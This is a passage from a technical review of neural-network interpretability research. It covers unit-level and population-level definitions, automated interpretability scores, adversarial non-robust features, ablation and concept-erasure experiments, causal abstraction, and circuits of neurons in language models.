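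Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test. They replaced the participants with an image-similarity network and scored each unit by the estimated probability of a correct choice, averaged over 20 trials. For single units, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80, close to 0.82, the maximum that random variation in people's answers would allow. The least interpretable units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 had average scores of 0.63 and 0.59, and people who later took the test with these units did about as well as the scores predicted.

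Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated score to examine more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6, so accuracy accounts for between a quarter and about a third of the variation in scores. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so the correlation does not show that greater accuracy makes units harder to interpret.

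Tracking one network through training avoids most of these differences. During 100 passes through ImageNet, a ResNet-50's average interpretability score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then slowly fell a little while accuracy kept rising. This would be expected if less interpretable features helped with the last gains in accuracy, but the scores do not show which units produced those gains.

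Even the lowest-ranked models averaged 0.80, where chance is 0.5, so most of their units were fairly easy to understand by this test. Some models had a separate group of units that scored just above chance, and these units account for much of the difference between models. Wider layers tended to score higher, as in the AlexNet experiment, which suggests that mixed concepts are one cause of low scores.

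The test can disagree with the unit-level definition. A unit whose strongest images look alike can score high without matching any named concept, and a unit that matches an abstract concept can score low if the concept's examples look different. The decline in scores as accuracy rises could therefore mean that more accurate networks mix more concepts in each unit, or that their units respond to things that look less alike.

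### An activation function that separates neurons

If training mixes concepts because mixing is useful, preventing it should have a cost. Researchers at Anthropic measured that cost in language models by replacing the nonlinearity in the MLP blocks with one called SoLU, short for softmax linear unit:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

The fractions multiplying the inputs add up to 1, so a larger fraction for one neuron leaves less for the others. In a layer of four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The input (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its former size. The layer therefore shrinks patterns spread over many neurons more than patterns that rely on one.

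With this change alone, models performed about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the whole layer's activity to a standard size, after SoLU. In a blind comparison of 600 neurons from models with 1 to 64 layers, evaluators quickly found a clear explanation for 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. Two models with similar performance can therefore differ greatly in how many of their neurons people can interpret.

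The extra normalisation complicates this result because, when no single neuron dominates, it can restore a spread-out pattern that SoLU had shrunk, which later layers can then use. The researchers suspect that this step improved performance partly by letting superposition back in through small activations. If so, SoLU made some features easier to read but hid others in activity that people rarely inspect. The evaluators, who were members of the research team, looked at text that activated each neuron strongly, so they would not have noticed the hidden features.

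The drop in performance before the normalisation step is perhaps more informative, because it suggests that the models were using patterns spread over many neurons. A decoder might still read familiar concepts from those patterns, so their usefulness is evidence against the idea that each neuron represents one concept, but not against defining interpretability at the population level.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

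In the AlexNet and ResNet experiments, researchers could compare trained networks only with other trained networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-organised solution that did not come from gradient descent, the usual training method. It is a small network that draws a skull by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel therefore shows its response to all possible inputs as a picture.

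The network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourite images from 15 candidates at a time and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The trained network's drawing looked identical to the original network's.

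In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appeared in early layers, and separate hidden units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units showed irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull matched only at the output, after 12 layers. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could resize the mouth or make the skull wink, while the same kind of change in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

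Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the information behind one concept, such as the skull's symmetry, is split into several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that things that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, possibly in large models too.

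Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they examined the trained network's principal components and when they changed its weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. This suggests that the network does not simply contain the same neat features along other directions. If the hypothesis is right, a better basis would not be enough to make such a network interpretable, which would count against decoders and dictionaries as well as single units. Decoding accuracy alone could fail to reveal the problem, since a decoder can read a concept from fractured pieces that together carry the information.

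But the skull is a limited test. The training data include every pixel of one fixed image, so the network has no new cases to generalise to and gains nothing from storing the symmetry only once. The evolved network is also an unusual comparison, because people selected its ancestors over many generations. For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer behavioural hints. GPT-3, from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such signs are harder to find in newer models.

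Gradient descent can also reach more regular solutions if training encourages them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw a Picbreeder butterfly and a second to compress the first network's hidden activity, and rewarded the first for making that activity easy to compress. The first network produced nearly the same image as an ordinarily trained network, but its hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

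Sheppard and colleagues then applied the method to a small transformer learning division modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the best version of the method, the median network reached 99% accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone, a standard penalty on large weights. In this case, networks with more regular features generalised faster. But regular features aren't necessarily interpretable, since a unit can have a simple pattern that matches no concept.

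There is also evidence that ordinary training separates concepts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five independent hidden processes and merged their outputs into a single token at each step, with nothing in the data to mark the five parts. Tracking each process takes two dimensions, so tracking all five separately takes 10. Tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242, of which 135 cover 95% of the variance. The trained transformer used about 10 dimensions, with each process in its own subspace at right angles to the others.

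Shai and colleagues found much the same in a model with 480 dimensions, which had room for all 242, so lack of space did not force the separation. When they made the processes depend on one another, the model still began with the separate form and only later added dimensions that improved its predictions. This is the opposite of fracturing, though the data were artificial and had a known structure. The processes occupied subspaces of the residual stream, which need not line up with single units, so the result supports the population-level definition more than the unit-level one.

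### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples suggest that, besides mixing familiar concepts, networks use patterns that people do not perceive at all. These examples are inputs, such as photographs, in which changes too small for people to notice make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the changes often work because they alter patterns that do predict the class.

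They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, which is broader than a unit or a direction. Let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f have an average of zero. The feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

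A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

A pattern can be reliable even if people can't see it. Suppose pictures have 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Each pixel is on average 0.01 above a neutral value in dog pictures and 0.01 below it in cat pictures, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. Nobody could see this difference. But averaging all the pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.003, so the average is a feature that identifies the animal more than 99.9% of the time. If an adversary darkens every pixel of a dog picture by 4/255, or about 0.016, the average falls to about 0.006 below neutral, and the feature indicates "cat" about 97% of the time.

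To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They altered each image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. In one version, each class always received the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. The visible features therefore pointed to the wrong class, so a new classifier trained on these images would do badly on normal photographs if it relied on those features. In a blog post about the work, the researchers report that it classified 44% of the normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

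The patterns thus carry over to new, unaltered images, so they are not merely flaws of the first classifier. The online journal *Distill* published replies by several research groups, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that even initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the findings.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five medical data sets, with randomly chosen wrong labels. Networks trained on non-robust features alone reached 59% balanced accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images (11% by guessing), and 82% on a pneumonia set (50% by guessing). They also trained networks to resist adversarial changes, which discourages the use of non-robust features. The next table compares these networks with ordinary ones on the original test images and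 on versions with blur, noise and similar corruptions.

| Data set | Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| PathMNIST | Corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST | Original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| OctMNIST | Corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Across the five sets, discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on the original images by 2 to 12 points. On corrupted images, ordinary training did worse than training that discouraged these features for every set except the pneumonia one. The features are therefore useful mainly when new images resemble the training images. Mouton and colleagues conclude that a developer must choose between accuracy under normal conditions and reliability when conditions change.

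Other work limits the claim further. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such features are as useful as visible ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), they do poorly in self-supervised learning and when transferred to new tasks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples exploit one network's blind spots and involve no predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases, and the 44% result still stands.

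A feature can also be non-robust and still be interpretable. Ilyas and colleagues infer from the fragility of non-robust features that people cannot understand them, but they did not test whether anyone could learn to describe one. In the pixel calculation above, the feature is average brightness, which is easy to explain even though nobody can see the difference.

Neither definition rules out these features, because both measure whether activity matches a concept, not which properties of the image produce the match. A unit or decoder that relied entirely on patterns invisible to people would still count as a dog detector if it were active on exactly the right photographs.

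### Chess concepts that people had not named

People may be able to learn some unfamiliar features. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human, so it may use concepts that players have never described. Researchers led by Lisa Schut looked for directions in its activations that separated its preferred lines of play from slightly worse ones. They kept directions that could be used to teach another network to choose AlphaZero's moves and that human games did not already explain well.

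Four top grandmasters then solved chess positions chosen to illustrate these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new positions of the same kinds. All four improved. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few participants and there is no obvious way to separate the effect of learning the concepts from that of general practice. But the study is evidence that experts, at least, can learn some useful features that have no name.

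Before the study, nobody could have labelled positions with these concepts, so neither Network Dissection nor an ordinary probe could have found them. If players adopt the concepts, researchers can label positions with them, and the network will score higher under both definitions even though its weights haven't changed. Interpretability in this sense depends on what people know as well as on what training produced. The vertical-rail detector that Mu and Andreas described is a simpler example.

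### Steps that make sense only within a computation

People might learn every useful regularity in the data and still be unable to interpret some parts of a network. The opposite view, sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis, holds that a network computes entirely with features that correspond to directions in its activations, and that each feature has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If both claims are true, a large enough catalogue of features would fully describe the network.

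Critics of the hypothesis accept that many concepts correspond to directions but doubt that all of a network's computation works this way. For example, a network adding 47 and 38 might have a unit that represents the carried 1, which does not match any digit of the two numbers or of the answer. Someone who knows the procedure for addition can explain this unit immediately, but the examples that activate it might look like an odd assortment of sums. A decoder could detect the carry perfectly, but only if a researcher already suspected that the network was carrying and labelled the sums accordingly.

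Other knowledge may have no feature of its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, which occupy a particular place in a system and stand for something, from tacit ones, which exist only in how the system behaves. A chess network could store the rule for knights as a feature, but another part would have to apply that rule. If applying a rule always required another stored rule, the chain would never end, so at some point the network must act correctly without a further feature to guide it.

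For example, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It may prefer one move to another because the positions that followed it had a higher average value over a long search. The preference is easy to find, but the reason for it may lie in the whole search and not in any unit or direction.

A larger dictionary of features can also make a network harder to understand. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six features. A large enough dictionary might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Each would have a clear label, but the dictionary would hide that the network represents colour and shape separately.

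These arguments show what could happen, but not how much of a trained network works this way. That is hard to measure because current methods may not distinguish a network that does not compute with directions from one whose directions people cannot understand. Researchers have found some intermediate cases. For example, certain language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two directions that mean little separately. The circle can work without any single unit or axis matching a day. A linear decoder can still pick out Tuesday, because a straight line can separate any one point on the circle from the other six. But seven such decoders, one for each day, would not by themselves reveal that the days form a cycle.

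## Whether the network uses what correlates or can be decoded

A decoder that picks out Tuesday from a circle of activations shows that the day can be read from them, but not that the network uses it to produce an answer. Finding a unit that is active only on Tuesdays doesn't show this either. Both definitions are based only on how activity matches labels, without regard to what the rest of the network does with that activity.

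### A unit that only copies

Suppose a network must report whether a concept A is present. Unit u₁ equals A and determines the output y. Unit u₂ copies u₁, but its weight into the output is zero:

u₁ = A, u₂ = u₁

y = 1 × u₁ + 0 × u₂

Each unit has a correlation and an IoU of 1 with A, so each is a perfect detector under the unit-level definition. A decoder can read A from either unit, and if its training penalises large squared weights, it will give each a weight of 0.5. But setting u₁ to zero makes y zero on every input, while setting u₂ to zero never changes y.

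A decoder can also give no weight to a unit that matters. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) describes a chain in which one feature of brain activity affects a person's response only through another. A decoder given both features needs only the later one, so it gives no weight to the earlier one, even though the earlier one is also a cause of the response. Researchers therefore have to manipulate the activity as well as decode it to find out what a task needs, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out.

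### Removing selective units

The simplest manipulation is ablation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set one unit at a time to zero in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared the effect on the test loss with the unit's class selectivity, measured by the index that Leavitt and Morcos later built into a training penalty.

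In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units mattered less, though most of this negative correlation came from early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues conclude that methods that focus on highly selective units may be misleading. They acknowledge that they tested only selectivity for classes, so their result may not apply to detectors of things many classes share, such as trees.

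Removing a unit can also greatly reduce accuracy on single classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. The test set has the same number of images for each class, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops, and these two classes contribute only (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

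The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy would look big partly by chance, so the experiment needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random and removed one of the new directions at a time. The largest drops were smaller than when they removed the original units. This adds causal evidence to the earlier rotation experiment by showing that the layer's own axes concentrate information that the network needs for particular classes.

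The reply explains the ImageNet result better than it explains the other two. In a network with ten classes, removing a unit on which one class depended completely could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, and the original test should have detected that. Selectivity also predicts the damage to a single class poorly. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude in Zhou and colleagues' data, with some highly selective units critical to a class and many others unimportant.

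### Removing and activating units with known labels

In the scene classifier with the airplane unit, Bau and colleagues looked for the units that mattered most to each class. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes. The top four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered this accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%.

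| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (50% by guessing) | All 365 classes (0.27% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this, because the ranking used training images and the accuracies come from new ones. Units important to many classes also matched concepts better than units important to one class or none, which may be another reason why class selectivity predicts so little.

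Bau and colleagues chose the units in this experiment by how much damage removing them caused. The experiment therefore shows that a few units matter a great deal, but not that a unit with a good label is likely to matter. Their experiments on image generators started from the labels instead. A generator turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture, so its units are active before the picture exists and cannot be detecting anything in it. A unit whose activity matches trees may help to draw them, or its activity may only correlate with them.

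In a generator of church pictures, setting the 20 units that best matched trees to zero reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Forcing 20 door units to be active added doors in a style and size that suited the building, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The labels therefore identified units with the expected effect, but not all of them, since nearly half of the tree area remained. The effect of the door units also depended on the surrounding part of the picture.

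### Units that decode well and units that matter

Hayne and colleagues ran the corresponding test on the units that work best for linear decoding. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into a 4 × 4 grid by selectivity (here, average activity on pictures of the class minus average activity on other pictures) and by overall average activity, with the same number of units in each cell. They trained a decoder on each cell. Separately, they set all the units in the cell to zero and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes.

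Decoders did best on cells at both extremes of selectivity, whose units were much more or much less active for the class. Removing the units that were less active for the class had no effect. Removing the cell with the highest selectivity and highest average activity did the most damage on average in all four networks tested, though other cells also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. In one AlexNet layer, removing this high-activity cell moved "bookcase" down almost 300 places, whereas "junco", a kind of bird, never fell more than 60 in any layer. Hayne and colleagues suggest that selectivity alone predicts damage poorly because it doesn't separate these active units from quiet ones that have little effect.

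Some of this interaction follows from how ablation works. If a unit has activation a and outgoing weight w, setting it to zero changes the next layer's input by wa, which is small when a is near zero. The ranking was measured only on pictures of the target class, and a unit that is active on everything except bookcases is already almost inactive on pictures of bookcases. The network could use that inactivity to recognise bookcases, and ablation would miss it, so switching the unit on would be a better test.

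### Erasing a concept that a decoder can read

A decoded concept usually lies along a direction that involves many units, so removing single units may not remove it. To erase a direction w of length 1 from a layer's activity h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

In the two rotated units from earlier, concept A lies along w = (0.71, −0.71). An input with both concepts has activity (1.41, 0). Erasing A changes this to (0.71, 0.71), the activity for B alone, so a next layer that uses only B gives the same output as before.

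Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that can be decoded from it. They trained a linear decoder for a property on the last layer, erased the directions it used, and repeated this with new decoders until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

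| Property | Directions removed | Decoder accuracy | Word accuracy before | After removing random directions | After erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
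| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Decoders could identify where phrases start and end, but BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was erased. Part of speech mattered a lot, since erasing it hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical role is much weaker evidence, because erasing it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layers, and removing any 738 would leave little information for predicting words.

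Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between decoder accuracy and importance (0.085). Six properties are too few to show that there is no correlation, and the raw accuracies are hard to compare because always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for types of name and 11% for grammatical roles. The phrase markers are a better example of information that is easy to decode but that the prediction step does not need.

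That finding applies to one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so the information may have been slightly useful when the word was hidden.

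Erasure can also remove more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues tested this by supplying the correct labels again and retraining the prediction step. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical role, so the erased directions had held other useful information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the procedure with two methods that disturb the rest of the activity less. Both passed the paper's control tests, which the original erasure method failed.

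### Swapping activations

Erasing a concept shows whether the output depends on it, but not whether the network uses it the way a researcher supposes. Causal abstraction tests this by comparing the network with an explicit algorithm. The researcher pairs each variable of the algorithm with part of a layer, then runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. During the base run, the researcher replaces a part's activity with its activity from the source run. The algorithm predicts the resulting output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output.

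*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* analyzes a small network that compares two pairs of numbers and outputs whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. Two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and both are zero exactly when the first pair is equal. The two units together therefore represent the algorithm's variable "first pair equal". Suppose the first pair is unequal in a base input and equal in a source input. Replacing both units' values on the base input with their values on the source input flips the network's answer, as changing the variable does in the algorithm.

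A swap can also follow a direction. Take the two rotated units again, with a base input that contains only B, at (0.71, 0.71), and a source that contains only A, at (0.71, −0.71). Along the direction v = (0.71, −0.71), the two differ by 1, so swapping in the source's value for A gives

h_base + 1 × v = (0.71, 0.71) + (0.71, −0.71) = (1.41, 0)

This is the activity for an input with both concepts. Swapping only u₁ would have changed nothing, since it is 0.71 in both runs, and swapping only u₂ would have turned A on but also turned B off. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces distributed alignment search, which finds such directions automatically. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation of the layer until swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesized algorithm predicts.

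### What interventions can miss

Removing a single unit can fail to reveal its role if another unit carries the same information. In a variant of the copy example, both units read A directly from the input, and y is 1 whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit leaves the output correct, so only removing both shows that the network needs them. Leavitt and Morcos consider this a serious weakness of single-unit ablation. Training with dropout encourages such copies. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost little training accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped during training.

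Removing groups of units helps, but a layer of 512 units has more than 130,000 pairs and far more groups of ten. Zhou and colleagues therefore searched greedily: at each step they removed the unit whose absence most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, whereas removing random units made almost no difference.

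The network was also trained with every unit present. Ablating a unit shows whether the finished network depends on it, but a network trained without that unit might have done equally well. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised selectivity during training, and accuracy barely fell.

Interventions can also put a layer into a state that no input produces. Suppose a layer's normal activity fills a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping coordinates can do this for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also observed such states with three common methods, including distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders.

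An unnatural state is often harmless. If v is the unnatural part added to the activity h, and the next layer's weights W satisfy Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. But an unnatural state can activate a pathway that is normally silent. Suppose unit u₂ carries A but has no effect on the output, while u₃ affects the output but is zero on every normal input. Writing the activity as (u₂, u₃), a swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71) from a source with A at (1, 0) into a base without A at (0, 0) produces (0.5, 0.5). Now u₃ is active and the output changes, so the direction seems to carry A to the output, though neither unit normally does. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the swap to stay close to natural activity. This preserved the accuracy of the swaps in a language model with 7 billion parameters, but they regard it as an initial step.

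The replacement value matters in ablation too. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues unexpectedly found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, possibly because many ReLU units are inactive on most images and strongly active on a few, which makes zero a more typical value for them than the average.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Swapping activations was meant to avoid the weakness of decoders, but it has a similar triviality problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map from a layer to the algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, not just a rotation, then every network perfectly matches every algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that different inputs always lead to different activity in each layer, that for each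 possible output, every layer has some activity that produces it, that there are enough units for the algorithm's variables, and that the possible inputs can be listed.

A complicated enough map, like an unrestricted decoder, can compute the algorithm's variables from the activity even if the network never computes them. After a swap, the map can convert the result into whatever activity makes the network give the predicted answer. The researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network.

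This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for Pythia language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Nonlinear maps matched a simple algorithm to models with 31 and 70 million parameters that cannot do the task, and matched it perfectly to models with random weights. On a task comparing two pairs of numbers, the most complex map reached over 80% with an untrained network. The random networks serve the same purpose here as in control tasks for decoders.

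Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using only linear maps where there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They admit that they have no principled way to weigh the two.

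Of their three kinds of map, one that leaves the neuron axes unchanged suits the unit-level definition of interpretability, and a rotation suits the population-level one. The third, an unrestricted map, makes the test as uninformative as an unrestricted decoder does. Restricting the map does not make the answer unique, though. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same network and algorithm can have several valid alignments.

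Philosophers met this difficulty much earlier. A proposal from the 1960s was that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states so that the transitions agree. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recommends judging mappings by how well they support generalisation and prediction. One result from Sutter and colleagues favours this approach. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

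### Adding a causal requirement to each definition

If the unit-level definition included a causal requirement, a unit would have to match a concept, and changing the unit would have to change the output as the concept's presence or absence would. The copy u₂ would no longer count as a detector, but the bed unit still would for the scenes that depend on it. Researchers would have to test units in groups as well as singly, because single-unit tests would reject two detectors that can replace each other. The rotated units would still fail, because swapping u₂ changes two concepts at once.

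The population-level definition would require the direction that a decoder finds to pass a swap test on new inputs, with the map restricted in advance. Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer would then not count as interpretable when the word to be predicted is visible. But this requirement would not answer the objection that decoders make every supervised network interpretable, because a classifier's answer always depends on what its output layer decodes about the trained classes.

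## Whether single neurons in language models have single meanings

In 2023, two studies found that hardly any neurons in a language model had a clear explanation. In one, Bricken and colleagues had one author rate neurons and SAE features from a one-layer model without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples drawn evenly from eleven ranges of activation, not just the strongest. Scores ran from 0 to 14 and reflected the rater's confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the text that activated the neuron or feature and the words that the neuron or feature made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

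*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote an explanation, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons, and over 1,000 of the explanations (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

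That score was lenient in the passages it used. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most, and one version of the score mixed strongly activating passages with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues later found correlation unreliable on this kind of sample. But the score also depended on GPT-4's skill, and OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations. A low score could therefore reflect a poor explanation of an understandable neuron.

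Many researchers took polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition and turned to SAEs. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, as the pair of rotated units showed. Even so, SAEs kept doing better than neurons in comparisons of interpretability. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found SAE features much more interpretable than neurons, even when it kept only each layer's most active neurons.

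### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Several studies in 2026 reached a more favourable view of neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that can produce a behaviour by themselves. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. Arora and colleagues kept the units with the greatest estimated influence on m, set all the others to their average activation, and computed

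faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_none is the value of m when every unit is set to its average. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every unit averaged and 4.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. A second measure sets only the circuit's units to their averages and keeps everything else, which should bring m close to m_none.

About 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect results on both measures, similar to circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. First, those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, each of which sums contributions from all the neurons. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Second, the usual way of estimating a unit's influence is noisy in deep models, and a better method closed the remaining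 gap.

A circuit of only 200 neurons can still be hard to read, since each neuron could respond to a confusing mixture of inputs. Arora and colleagues therefore also traced how the model gets from a city to its state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented steps such as finding the state, and changing them changed the answer. But both tasks are narrow. Setting the neurons outside the circuit to their average activations also preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to account for their differences.

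### One main job for each sign

Cammarata makes a broader claim, about most neurons in a model. Neurons in many current language models have a gate, and two weighted sums of the input x determine the activation:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. If g·x is 4 and u·x is −3, the gate is open and the activation is about −11.8. If g·x is −4 and u·x is 3, the gate is closed and the activation is about −0.2. A neuron can therefore be strongly active with either sign, and Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles".

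Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Counting poles gives a higher rate of single jobs than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. Most of those neurons would still have two jobs in total, unless the poles were related. The unit-level definition treats a neuron as one scalar, so it would count many of them as polysemantic.

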